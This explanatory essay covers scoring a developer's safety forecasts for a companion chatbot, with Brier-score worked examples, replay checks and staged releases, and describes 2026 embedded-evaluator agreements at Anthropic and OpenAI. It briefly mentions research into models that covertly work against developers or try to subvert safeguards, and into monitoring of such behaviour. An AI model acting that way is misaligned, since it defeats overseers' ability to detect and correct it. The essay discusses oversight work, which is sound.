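Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely wrong one scores 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. For several forecasts, the developer averages the scores. (Brier's original formula also counted the probability of the event not happening, which doubles the result.)

Suppose the developer forecasts a 20% chance that the chatbot will give bad advice more than 10 times a day, on average, in January 2027. Suppose also that two of the developer's last five releases exceeded that rate, so the baseline is 40%.

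| What happens | Developer's score (20%) | Baseline's score (40%) |
|---|---|---|
| The rate stays at 10 or below | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 | (0.4 − 0)² = 0.16 |
| The rate exceeds 10 | (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 | (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36 |

If the rate stays at or below 10, the developer's forecast of a 20% chance that it would exceed 10 beats the baseline. This is weak evidence of skill, because a careless forecast of 0% would have scored even better. If the rate exceeds 10, the forecast was not necessarily wrong, since events with a 20% chance happen one time in five. The developer needs dozens of forecasts, preferably about different behaviours and releases, before the average score is good evidence of skill.

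The score rewards honest forecasts. If the developer believes the chance is 20% and reports 20%, its expected score is 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. If it reports 0% to make the chatbot look safer, its expected score is 0.2, which is worse because lower scores are better.

For very rare events, this incentive almost disappears. If an event has a 1 in 1,000 chance, forecasts of 0% and 0.1% both have an expected score of about 0.001. A logarithmic score, like the one OpenAI used for its replay forecasts, works better because it gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of 0% for an event that then happens.

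### When the forecast leads to a fix

A forecast can fail to come true because someone acted on it. If the developer predicts 80 cases of bad advice a day, retrains the chatbot and then observes 8, scoring the forecast against the retrained version would penalise the developer for fixing the problem.

A developer that retrains a model before release can make separate forecasts for the original and retrained versions. It scores the retrained version's forecast against real use. To check the original's forecast, it can replay conversations from after the release, with the original version writing the replies. If the forecast was 80 cases of bad advice per million conversations and the original produces about that many, the forecast was good. Like any replay, this tests only the model's replies, not how users would have responded to them.

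Without such a check, the developer's record covers only the versions it considered safe enough to release. Its forecasts for those versions could have an excellent average score even if it were wrong every time it predicted harm. The developer would then be spending money to fix harmless models, and its published scores would not show this.

A staged release is another solution. The developer gives the new version to a random group of users, promises not to change it for a month unless the rate passes a stated limit, and then scores the forecast. The group must be large enough to give a useful estimate of the rate. At 8 cases per million conversations, a group with 1% of the traffic would produce only two or three cases in 30 days. A group with 10% would produce about 24, enough to estimate the full-scale rate at roughly 5 to 12 cases a day. Volunteers are a poor substitute for a random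 group because people who sign up for early versions may be less lonely or more technically skilled than other users.

A staged release is acceptable only if the developer can reverse the harms it might cause. It would be wrong to expose users to a version that might encourage suicide just to find out whether a forecast was right.

### Who gets to check the results

The developer sets the thresholds, runs the tests and scores the forecasts, so outsiders have to trust it unless someone else can inspect the evidence. In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, committed their companies to embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Later that month, leading AI companies also signed a voluntary White House accord that provided for independent external auditors or evaluators.

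In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, argues that outsiders need to see more than the finished model. It points out that the problems behind the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development. Risks also depend on a company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can examine by prompting a model.

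Companies have good reasons to keep some evidence confidential. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that some of it could help malicious actors, and that details of computing power and training are commercially sensitive. Developers could also train models on published test questions, which would make later scores meaningless, and people who confide in a companion chatbot don't expect strangers to read their conversations.

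These arguments apply only to publishing the raw material, so an assessor could still see it and publish conclusions. Assessors can also say how much the secrecy affects their conclusions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, examined AI agents used inside four companies and stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that, except where noted, the companies had withheld nothing else important to its conclusions. METR (2026) also reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report and published both its original and updated reviews, with an explanation of the differences.

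Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. OpenAI's arrangements took longer and caused more conflict. In October it fired three employees, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a CNBC story carried by Formosa Deportiva.

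On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* and in the assessors' own statements.

| Assessor | Task at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months examining whether models try to subvert safeguards and whether OpenAI would notice |
| Goodfire | Researchers analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own staff |
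| METR | One assessment looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; another concerns its monitoring |
| Transluce | A team works on site for six weeks, reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests |

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's publication terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal, so readers would know that information is missing but not what it is.

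Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and the choice of assessors but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, made the same criticism in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), objecting that assessors can speak freely only with pre-approved employees and can't read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

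I think the critics are right about the pledge, since an ordinary employee doesn't need permission to talk to colleagues. The agreements could still let outsiders answer questions they couldn't answer before. An assessor with the test records for a model like GPT-6.1 Astra could confirm which evaluations it failed, by how much, and whether the pass mark was set before the results were known, without publishing any test questions. Transluce's review of internal tests comes closest to this. It is too early to judge the results because Apollo's four months will end in March 2027 at the earliest.

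Evaluators' financial ties to AI companies are also in dispute. Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to work as an embedded evaluator, and the two already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators published an open letter opposing other significant commercial ties between assessors and the companies they assess. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own equity in the company. Banning equity removes one motive for a favourable report, but a consultant could still write one to avoid losing future business.

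Access may make little difference if nobody has to act on the findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if they have little influence on development decisions. The companion chatbot's developer could give its assessor the dated forecasts, the frozen grader and a sample of conversations whose users have agreed to share them. It could also commit to delaying the launch if the assessor finds that the chatbot missed a threshold.
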